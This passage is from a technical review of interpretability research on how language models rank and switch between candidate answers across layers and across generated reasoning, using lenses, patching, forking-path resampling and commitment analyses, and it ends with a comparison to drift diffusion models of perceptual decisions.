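The pattern is clearer in tasks with a fixed list of answers. Gupta and colleagues showed the models four worked examples and then a question from MMLU or one of three classification tasks, including SST, in which the model labels a text's sentiment "positive" or "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, then stayed near the top and competed with one another in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer. An option that leads halfway through may therefore be the model's default rather than an early answer to the question.

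To test the two phases without the lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching between tasks. They copied the answer-slot vector after a given layer from a run on a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. They left the rest of the MMLU prompt unchanged, so the remaining layers could still draw on it. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D after a patch in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in the later layers. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only the valid options in the top ranks.

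The lens and the patches gave different results on Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the change too late. "Neutral" stayed near the top on the sentiment task although it was not an option, and on MMLU one of the letters sometimes appeared only in lower case. The patches show that the answer slot comes to hold a set of possible answers partway through the network. They don't show how the model then picks one, because any sentiment word counted as a success, even if it was the wrong label.

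### How suddenly the choice is made

In some newer models, one option pulls ahead abruptly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most in rank among the options, on average. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the leading option was correct 26% of the time before that layer, which is close to guessing, 87% after it, and 86% at the final layer.

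Some layer must have the largest jump even if the ranking changes gradually, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of that jump. It was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and reached 80% by the last layer. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the model's eventual answer had an average rank of 2.72 before layer 18 and 1.97 after it, compared with 2.5 for a random order. On many questions, another answer still ranked higher after layer 18.

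Given these results, if layer 4 were the decision layer in the five-layer example, B's lead of 0.8 at layer 3 would come from a part of the network where the order of the letters is close to random. We could then learn almost nothing from that lead about how close B came to winning.

### The order in which ranks settle

Lower-ranked candidates keep changing places after the top candidate has settled. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT2-XL with the logit lens, counting a rank as settled once the same token holds it through the final layer. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five ranks tended to settle in order. An image model showed the same tendency, as did a speech model for its top three ranks.

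Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model settles its top-ranked token, then its second-ranked token, and so on, as a series of separate tasks. A simple classifier predicted from a layer's vector which rank the model was about to settle with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, they took two positions in a text where GPT2-XL eventually predicted the same word but settled on it at different layers. When they copied the vector from the position that settled earlier into the other one, the prediction there often settled at once. Vectors from before the settling layer almost never had this effect.

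The arithmetic of rankings could also explain this order, though less interestingly. If the first and second tokens swap places, both ranks change at the same layer, so second place can settle before first only if another token jumps over the one in second place. The second token can also swap with the third, which leaves first place unchanged. Gaps between neighbouring scores also tend to shrink further down a ranking. Among many random scores that follow a bell curve, the gap between first and second is on average about twice the gap between second and third, so a small late change disturbs the lower ranks more easily. Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. They conclude that the order is built into the transformer design, but the arithmetic of rankings would produce it as well. The copying result may also have a simpler explanation,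 which is that the copied vector already ranked the predicted word first.

Whatever its cause, the pattern also appears partly in newer models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the top option's rank changed less after the decision layer than the other options' ranks did, although they tracked only four answer labels. A middle-layer reading is therefore less reliable for identifying the runner-up than the winner.

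### Right answers that lose late

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt described models that seem to have the right answer partway through their layers and then lose it. They gave 11 models worked examples with consistently wrong labels, so that all items of one class carried the label of another, and then asked for the label of a new item. Up to a certain layer, the logit lens showed about the same accuracy with false examples as with true ones. After that layer, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on 12 of the 14 datasets.

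If the later layers reduce accuracy, removing them should improve it. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the datasets for three of the models.

| Model | True examples, full model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Removing the late layers had a real effect in GPT-J, recovering about 10 points. It recovered less than 3 points in the other two models, where the standard errors were about 1.5 points.

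Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads, the parts of an attention module that copy information from earlier positions. Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads raised its accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late multi-layer perceptrons left it at 38.0%. Removing five heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples shrank the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average, whereas removing five random heads barely reduced it. The right answer ranked first in the middle layers only when the labels were meaningful words. When the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", those layers did no better than chance.

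Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a more extreme case in which eight worked examples all carried the label "cat" and the item to classify described a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these items right. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it.

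The lens reading is weaker evidence than it looks. With a balanced mix of labels, the curve also started near 100% and fell to 49%, although nothing in those prompts was misleading. All the items in this measure described dogs, so a lens that favoured the word "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would give 100% in both conditions. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels any such bias, but this only removes it from the difference between the curves, not from the peak they share. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether the bias explains the peak.

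Liu's patching experiments work without a lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs at three layers from a run with balanced labels into the run with "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. This locates the layers through which the misleading labels act, but it doesn't show whether "dog" was ahead of "cat" at any layer in the unpatched run.

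Counts of late losses need a similar check against the number of times a wrong answer led midway and lost. *CoRect* (2026), a study of conflicts between prompts and learned knowledge, reports 154 cases in which the correct answer surfaced in the middle layers and faded later, and 128 in which it stayed dominant until the last layer. When the candidates are option letters, chance alone produces many apparent losses. If four letters were in random order at each of five independent layers, a given letter would lead at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower. Chance is also a poorer explanation when the answer has to rise to the top of the whole vocabulary, as in *CoRect*.

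Taking more than one reading per layer can help find what makes a candidate fall in the late layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count the letters in a word, applies the logit lens twice in each layer, before the attention module and before the multi-layer perceptron. If the correct count becomes less probable from one reading to the next, the module between them is the likely cause.

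### Remembered facts against facts in the prompt

If a prompt states that the Louvre is in Rome and then asks where the Louvre is, the model's training supports "Paris" and the prompt supports "Rome". Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. It is a convenient way to test how candidates compete because the source of each one is known.

According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. But in 2025 the ParaConflict study by Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not simply the sum of their separate effects. Measuring a fixed set of "memory heads" is therefore an unreliable way to tell how strong the remembered answer is.

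The outcome depends in part on how well the model learned the fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the prompt in 84.6% of cases when its knowledge of the fact was least certain and in 53.8% when it was most certain. The study estimates certainty from the popularity of the fact's subject. Across five models, each one-unit increase in log-popularity cut the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%. This fits the gap-and-push picture, with a well-learned fact starting from a larger lead. The result applies when the model's own answer is already active, for instance because the model stated it before seeing the contrary passage.

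Other measures of certainty may not work as well. *Three Regimes* also cites 2024 research in which resistance to the prompt had almost no correlation (0.003) with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Popularity correlated only slightly more strongly (−0.10). The best predictor was whether the fact is of a kind that changes over time (−0.27).

Learned knowledge still competes with the supplied passage in stronger models. *Task Matters* (2025) compared models on tasks that require them to follow the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in the study, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its learned knowledge than when there was no contradiction.

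Two remembered facts can also conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a GPT2-XL that had learned contradictory facts with one that had not. Under the logit lens, the two models' uncertainty fell together through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40 of 48, which suggests that the conflict emerges late. However, the measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it does not show which fact was more probable before then.

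### Decoding that contrasts layers

If true answers tend to gain ground in the later layers, a model's output could be improved by rewarding the candidates that rise. This is the idea behind DoLa, a decoding method by Chuang and colleagues. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, explain and test it. At each step, DoLa uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer P whose distribution differs most from that of the final layer L. It then scores each token x by how much its probability has grown between the two:

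DoLa score(x) = log q_L(x) − log q_P(x)

Here q_L and q_P are a token's probabilities at the final and earlier layers. The method excludes tokens whose final probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, since otherwise a very unlikely token could rank first because its probability grew from almost zero.

For two candidates, the new gap is the final gap minus the earlier one. In the five-layer example, A finishes 1.0 ahead after trailing by 0.8 at layer 3. If DoLa picks layer 3, the new gap is 1.0 − (−0.8) = 1.8, and A wins more clearly. If A had instead led by 1.5 at layer 3, the new gap would be 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and DoLa would choose B although A has the higher final score. With the fraction set to 0.1, the cut-off is 0.07, so B (0.26) is eligible and C (0.03) is not.

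The original DoLa study reported gains on Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using DoLa's best settings for each model. DoLa raised the share of questions on which the single correct option scored highest from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. The share did not change for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. They also found that the original evaluation had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, which inflated some of the gains on Llama 1.

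The layer trajectories suggest why DoLa fails to transfer. The method relies on correct answers gaining on incorrect ones over a stretch of layers. In several models, Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until a certain layer, then began to rise together. Before that layer, the gap between them is almost entirely noise and bias from the lens. Subtracting it can add error to the final gap and at best leaves it unchanged.

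*TRACE* (2026) describes a later method that keeps each candidate's scores at every layer instead of contrasting two layers. It can also handle answers of several tokens. The model processes the question with each candidate answer, and the method computes a length-corrected score at every layer.

### What a trajectory adds to the final score

Suppose two questions both end with A ahead of B by 1.0. On the first, A led from the layer where the letters separated. On the second, B led for several layers after that point, and A passed it near the end. A forecast from the final scores would be the same for both questions, but the trajectories show that different layers determined the outcome. If A passed B late because attention heads copied A's label from worked examples, as in GPT-J, then changing the examples should restore B's lead. The same change may have little effect on the first question.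 Patching would be needed to confirm the role of the heads, but the trajectory indicates which layers to patch.

There is some evidence that a runner-up is more plausible if it settles into second place early. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases in which GPT2-XL's top prediction for the next word was wrong. The runner-up was the correct word 31.99% of the time when it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17.14% of the time when second place was still changing at the last layer. But they did not compare runners-up with equal final probabilities. Candidates that settle early may also tend to finish with higher scores, in which case much of the difference could be predicted from the final layer alone.

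How the winning answer rose through the layers is only a weak guide to whether it is right. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. On average, right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layers. Wrong answers levelled off at a lower probability, but this difference is also visible in the final score. Models tended to settle later on questions they got wrong. This correlation was positive in 97% of model-dataset combinations, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it may have hidden some differences. Lioubashevski and colleagues, who were interested in lower-ranked candidates, chose the logit lens partly for this reason.

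To test directly whether trajectories help, one could forecast flips on new questions from the final gap alone, then from the gap and a feature of B's trajectory, such as the last layer at which B led, and compare the two forecasts. Neither Lioubashevski and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues made this comparison.

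## Following candidates through the text a model writes

Lenses follow the candidates through the layers at a single answer slot. But many current models write out their reasoning first, and that text has usually settled the answer by the time they reach the slot. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the British head of state. A model that has written "The current year is 2021" will name Queen Elizabeth, and one that has written "2024" will name King Charles. In both cases the other name has almost no probability at the answer slot, even if the model came close to writing the other year. The choice between the names was made many tokens earlier, when the model wrote the year, and the other name would follow only from text that the model did not write.

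To find the leading answer at an earlier point in the text, researchers restart the model there and estimate the outcome distribution. In one text written by GPT-3.5, the leading answer at the first token had a share of about 40%, but a different answer had nearly 100% at the last token.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues' method, Forking Paths Analysis, has five steps:

1. Generate one reply, the base text, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at every position.
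2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5%, including the one in the base text. Append each to the base text up to that position, and let the model write 30 continuations.
3. Extract the final answer from every continuation. (The study used a second, cheaper model for this.)
4. Average the answers, weighting each token's continuations by that token's probability.
5. Look for positions where the resulting distribution changes abruptly.

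If o(t, w) is the distribution of answers after token w at position t, the fourth step is

o(t) = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · o(t, w)

Suppose a model writes a short calculation before answering the four-option question. At one position it writes "twice", which has a probability of 0.75. The only other likely token is "half", with 0.25. A researcher draws 100 continuations from each of the two tokens.

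| Next token | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twice" (base text) | 0.75 | 90 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| "half" | 0.25 | 10 | 86 | 3 | 1 |
| Outcome distribution | | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A's share is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, and it leads B by 1.0 in log-probability, as in the original example. Once "twice" is in the text, the lead grows to 2.7. If the model had drawn "half", B would lead by 2.2. A token is a forking token if replacing it changes the outcome distribution this sharply. By the end of the base text, B's probability might be 0.001. A reading at the answer slot would then show A leading by almost 7, even though 26% of continuations from the fork would have given B.

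The table counts all continuations of a token equally. The formula in the 2024 paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so the extra weight would count their probability twice and favour short texts.

To detect abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then used a statistical model to fit straight segments to this curve and estimate the change points between them. They accepted a change point if the data favoured at least one over none by a factor of more than nine. A single distance simplifies the calculation but can hide a change. If the leading answer switched from B to C and both were equally far from the starting distribution, the curve would stay flat.

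In tests on GPT-3.5 with 30 questions from each of seven tasks, the method found at least one change point in 63% of texts on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU and 27% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It found none on a simple coin-flip task. In one text about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Some forks fell on less obvious tokens, such as opening brackets in a maths problem.

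Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often the model would have left the base text for a different outcome, which a change point does not show. They added up the probabilities of the forking alternatives at each position to get a hazard. In the example, the distributions after "twice" and "half" are √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 apart, which exceeds the paper's threshold of 0.6, so the hazard is 0.25. The chance of passing every position without switching to a forking alternative is the product of (1 − hazard) over all positions. (The paper prints one minus the product of the hazards, which does not fit its falling curves.) The reported average of this chance at the end of the text was 0.13 on MMLU and 0.33 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

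### How many forks are real

The original analysis used about a million tokens for each text. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens on 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, or nearly 9 million per text. With up to a thousand continuations per alternative token, the outcome distribution was smooth except for jumps at a few positions.

Most jumps that appear with fewer samples are noise. If one token has nearly all the probability and A's true share is 0.70, 30 continuations give a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 30) ≈ 0.08, so two neighbouring positions with the same true share will often differ by 0.1. Small forks in the GPT-3.5 study are therefore doubtful, but noise of this size cannot explain a collapse like the one at "Mia".

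Neighbouring positions usually share nearly the same distribution, so the team pooled samples from the positions between change points. They estimate that pooling makes the analysis about four times as efficient and locates forks just as accurately. On the 21 questions with the largest forks, however, pooling was slightly worse than the raw counts. Sampling only at every 32nd token effectively missed the forks.

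### Cheaper ways to locate a fork

Reading the model's uncertainty about the next token takes almost no extra compute, but this uncertainty predicts forks poorly. A model may be split between two synonyms that lead to the same answer, or write a wrong step with high confidence. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tested several signals against outcome curves for four models, based on 16 continuations at each of up to 128 line breaks per text. The questions came from the mathematics competition AIME and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing positions by next-token uncertainty worked about as well as a simple rule based on line breaks.

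Forced answers worked better. In this method, the researcher cuts the text at a line break, adds words such as "So the final answer is", and reads the probabilities of the next token. If these differ greatly between two successive cuts, the text between them probably contains a fork. The study measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2:

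JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2

No forced answer's probability can change by more than √(2 JS), so a small divergence guarantees that any change is small. If the forced-answer probabilities in the example rose from 0.70 to 0.90 for A and fell from 0.26 to 0.06 for B, the divergence would be 0.04 and the limit 0.28, while each probability would have changed by 0.20.

In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the best signal was one of the study's three measures of change in the preferred answer. Having three measures in the comparison gave the approach an advantage, and the margins were small on GPQA. There, the average error in reconstructing the outcome curve was 5.94 to 5.99 for these measures and 6.04 for a separate model that read the text and rated each step.

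A forced answer measures what the model would answer if it had to stop, while resampling measures the distribution of outcomes if it continues. At the start of a long calculation, forced answers may be close to guesses even if 95% of continuations would reach the right result.

Two other studies describe the tokens at branching points. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide where to branch. On AIME problems, the chosen tokens were often variables, digits and operators, and 83% of them fell within or just after a key reasoning step. But many of these tokens may not change the answer, because they were selected by confidence. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three GSM8K problems on which Llama-3.2-3B's top choice at one position was a common token, such as a comma, and the text that followed left out part of the problem. Weakening the model's general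 preference for common tokens moved a token it had ranked second or third to the top, and the new text reached the right answer. The paper presents these cases only as illustrations.

### Internal vectors before and after a fork

If a model's internal vectors contain information about the continuations it might write, researchers could read the outcome distribution from those vectors without generating any of them. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested this idea in two ways on Llama-3.2 3B.

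The researchers first tested whether a model is easier to steer towards an answer while that answer is still probable. They collected 500 texts that ended in a target answer and 500 that ended in another answer, and subtracted the second group's average internal vector from the first group's. Adding this difference to the model's vectors during generation steers the model towards the target. They drew 10 steered continuations from each position in a base text, and measured success as the target's share of those continuations minus its share without steering.

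In the main example, selling a book for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution moved from "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering towards "3% profit" had worked fairly well until then, but almost never worked afterwards. Across the positions in this text, the logarithm of steering success correlated with the logarithm of the answer's probability without steering (R = 0.57). The average correlation over the four texts in the experiment was 0.64.

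Four texts are too few to establish a general relationship. Positions within a text are not independent observations, so one sharp drop in both curves could produce much of the correlation. Steering that starts later has fewer tokens left to affect, but this would suggest a gradual decline rather than the sudden one at token 114. Zur and colleagues also selected questions on which the model was unsure, where its most common answer appeared in only 4 to 6 of 10 samples. If the result holds more widely, the same intervention may work before a fork but fail after it.

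In the second test, they used 10 AQuA questions and trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at a position from the internal vector there. For comparison, they also trained probes on the vectors a different model, Gemma-2 2B, produced when reading the same text. The table gives the loss (lower is better) on held-out positions.

| Prediction | Loss (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 1.53 |
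| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma's vectors, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own vectors, layer 8 | 0.11 |

A probe on the vectors of another model, Gemma, achieved most of the improvement over the majority baseline, so that improvement probably came from the meaning of the text. Llama's own vectors reduced the loss by a further 0.08. This could reflect information about Llama's future choices that is not in the text, but Gemma is the smaller model and may represent the problems less well. The held-out positions came from the same texts as the training positions, and nearby positions tend to have similar outcome distributions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a probe would work on a new question.

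### Branching at the first token

The first token of a reply can determine whether the model reasons before answering. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, took the ten most likely first tokens and continued from each with greedy decoding. One question was the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model without chat training, answered "$60.00" under greedy decoding. When the reply began with its tenth choice, "We", the model worked through the calculation and reached the right answer, $64.

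To choose among the ten replies, Wang and Zhou used the difference in probability between the top two tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. In the four-option example, this margin would be 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44, without the logarithms used in the gap. For the glasses question, the margin was 0.03 in the greedy reply and 0.99 in the reply with the calculation.

On GSM8K, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. Taking the most common answer from ten replies produced by ordinary sampling gave 40.6%, because most of the samples began by answering directly. On the first 100 questions, choosing whichever of the ten replies had the largest margin gave 72% accuracy, while choosing the one with the highest overall probability gave 37%, below the 44% of greedy decoding.

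These results show that greedy decoding can hide an ability the model has. They are less useful for forecasting behaviour, since a tenth-choice token may have so little probability that the model almost never writes it. A forecast would have to weight each reply by its probability, as Forking Paths Analysis does. The large margins can also mislead, because once a calculation has reached $64, no other answer has much probability at the answer slot, even though most of the other first tokens led to $60.

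### When a reasoning model commits to an answer

Since 2025, much of the research on reasoning text has been about commitment, the point after which a model's preferred answer no longer changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting a greedily decoded text partway through cannot locate this point, because greedy decoding always reproduces the rest of the text, including the answer.

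One study measured the gap between "yes" and "no" answers at each token. It counted the model as committed from the first position where the eventual answer led by at least 2 and kept the lead until it appeared in the text. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, which took 37 to 54 tokens. The model also committed early to some wrong answers, so a settled preference is not evidence that the answer is right.

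In larger models, how early the final answer can be predicted depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, forced answers and probes often predicted the final answer from the start of the reasoning. A monitoring model that read only the text could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The monitor could decline to name an answer, which accounts for some of its delay on MMLU.

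The successful probes combined vectors from many positions. Linear probes on a single position's vector, the kind Zur and colleagues used, performed near chance. Boppana and colleagues tested on new questions, which is harder than predicting other positions in the same text.

Their probes also give some evidence about whether expressions of doubt are genuine. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.045 reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step on most MMLU questions, but 0.020 on those where the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. But such passages did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading, so a reader cannot use them to locate a fork.

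In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts off after each sentence and made the model answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, one sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence, with an effect typically 4.6 times that of the next most important sentence. The largest rise came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. The team kept only texts in which reasoning raised confidence in the answer by at least 0.5, so these figures exclude questions the model could already answer and those on which it stayed unsure.

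In some texts, the model held other answers with high confidence before the main rise and later dropped them. These intermediate answers are rivals to the final one, and they tended to recur. When GPT-OSS 20B solved the same mathematics problem several times, the sets of intermediate answers from two attempts had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. A few attempts may therefore be enough to list the main rivals on a question.

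Scalena and colleagues conclude that reasoning after the main rise has little effect on the answer. They tested this by altering 20% of the numbers in the text. GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer in 95% of cases when the changes came after the rise, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison favours their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when only the later part was wrong. When 50% of the numbers after the rise were altered, the answer still changed in 28% of cases.

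Other studies find later commitment. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B settled on its eventual wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of errors, and later in the rest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that when models were forced to answer partway through arithmetic problems, they often gave the correct answer early, then changed it, and settled on the correct one only near the end.

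Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a model is forced to answer after each of six sentences, and its top answers are B (0.28), A (0.80), A (0.80), B (0.55), A (0.70) and A (0.95). The largest rise in confidence comes at sentence 2, but A leads without interruption only from sentence 5. A forecaster should prefer the stricter definition, which requires an uninterrupted lead, because B's return at sentence 4 shows that the first rise had not settled the answer.

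Commitment to an answer appears across a model's layers as well as in its text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the answer's probability under the logit lens often rises sharply near the final layers. Removing the answer token's direction from the internal vectors changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. In the last layers, though, this removal acts directly on the answer's logit, so the result is weak evidence about how the model reached the answer.

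### Uncertainty over a whole text

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarised how uncertainty changes over an entire reasoning text instead of looking for one decisive point. They used three measures at every token. The first is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, and it peaks when p is 0.5. In the four-option example, entropy is about 0.75 and p(1 − p) is about 0.21. The third measure estimates how much the chosen token's probability would vary if the model's weights were slightly different, and it requires gradients with respect to all the weights.

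They applied each measure to both the next token and the eventual answer. For each of the six resulting curves, they recorded the average level in the early, middle and late parts of the text, the slope, and how closely the curve followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was correct.

On GSM8K, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, it ranged from 0.799 to 0.519, which is barely better than guessing. Uncertainty was generally higher, and fell less steeply, in texts that ended in a wrong answer. Entropy or p(1 − p) alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.78, so the compute-heavy gradients added little.

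Forecasting errors from the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. Many solutions to these short problems are not much longer than that, so the result may not hold for long reasoning texts. Forecasting errors also differs from forecasting flips, because a model can be wrong with a large lead over every rival answer or right by a narrow margin.

Text length is another possible confounder. *U-Space* (2026) inserted irrelevant counting sequences of increasing length before an answer while keeping the question and answer fixed. Uncertainty scores changed systematically, some rising and others falling, even though the model's preferred answer stayed the same. Comparisons of uncertainty profiles should therefore control for text length.

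### What access each measure requires

Several of these measures work without access to a model's weights.

| Measure | Access required |
|---|---|
| Shares of final answers from complete replies | Sampling only |
| Outcome distribution partway through a text | Sampling from a chosen beginning |
| Forking Paths Analysis, first-token branching | The same, plus probabilities of the likeliest next tokens |
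| Forced answers | A chosen beginning, plus token probabilities or repeated sampling |
| Entropy and p(1 − p) of the next token | Next-token probabilities |
| Gradient-based uncertainty | Model weights |
| Lenses, probes and steering | Internal vectors |

Researchers may be unable to use this method on commercial models, because it requires continuing a reply from a chosen beginning, and a provider may hide the reasoning or not let users write the start of a reply. An outside researcher can then only sample complete replies and count their answers. If "twice" or "half" is the only fork in the example, the counts would still show that the model answers A about 70% of the time and B 26%, but not which word separates the two answers, or that an attempt to change the answer is more likely to work before that word than after it.

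## Comparing candidate competition with evidence accumulation in perceptual decisions

In the five-layer example, B leads until A overtakes it at layer 4. In a written calculation, a single word can change which answer leads. Psychologists and neuroscientists see similar reversals in people and animals, and usually explain them by the accumulation of noisy evidence. If this account also held for language models, its mathematics would relate the size of a candidate's lead to the time a decision takes and to the chance of a reversal.

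### The moving-dots task and the drift diffusion model

In the standard experiment, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots move together to the left or right, and the rest move at random. The observer reports the shared direction with an eye movement or by moving a handle. Answers are slower and less accurate when the share of dots moving together, called the coherence, is low.

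The drift diffusion model explains both effects with a single running total, x, which starts at zero and changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW

In a short time dt, the total moves by v dt on average, where the drift v is proportional to the coherence. The term s dW adds random noise of size s. The observer chooses "right" when x reaches an upper bound, +a, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −a. If the dots move to the right, the model predicts

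accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

*Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* uses these formulas, with s = 1, to predict people's choices from the decision times they report. Measured times also include a fixed delay for seeing the dots and moving. With s = 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Drift v | Bound a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
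|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Halving the drift makes decisions slower and less accurate. Doubling the bound restores the accuracy, but the decision then takes more than three times as long. An observer can therefore trade speed for accuracy by moving the bounds.

The running total is closely related to the gap between two candidate answers' scores. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds that the dots are moving right, given the total x, are 2vx/s². In the second row of the table, the observer stops at log-odds of 1.0, which is also A's lead over B in the four-option example. Softmax turns that lead into the same percentage, so 73% of the samples that give A or B give A. But the model produces each answer with one random draw from fixed scores, without accumulating any noise. Choice frequencies alone therefore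 cannot show that a model accumulates evidence. Testing for accumulation requires decision times, intermediate states or controlled changes to the evidence.

### Competing accumulators

The drift diffusion model keeps a single running total, so evidence for "right" is also evidence against "left". Other versions give each option its own accumulator, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* explains that the two versions are mathematically equivalent if the evidence for the two options is perfectly anti-correlated.

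Accumulators can also inhibit each other. Suppose that each total leaks away at rate k and suppresses its rival with strength c:

dx₁ = (I₁ − k x₁ − c x₂) dt + noise

dx₂ = (I₂ − k x₂ − c x₁) dt + noise

Here I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence for the two options. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x₁ − x₂) = (I₁ − I₂ − (k − c)(x₁ − x₂)) dt + noise

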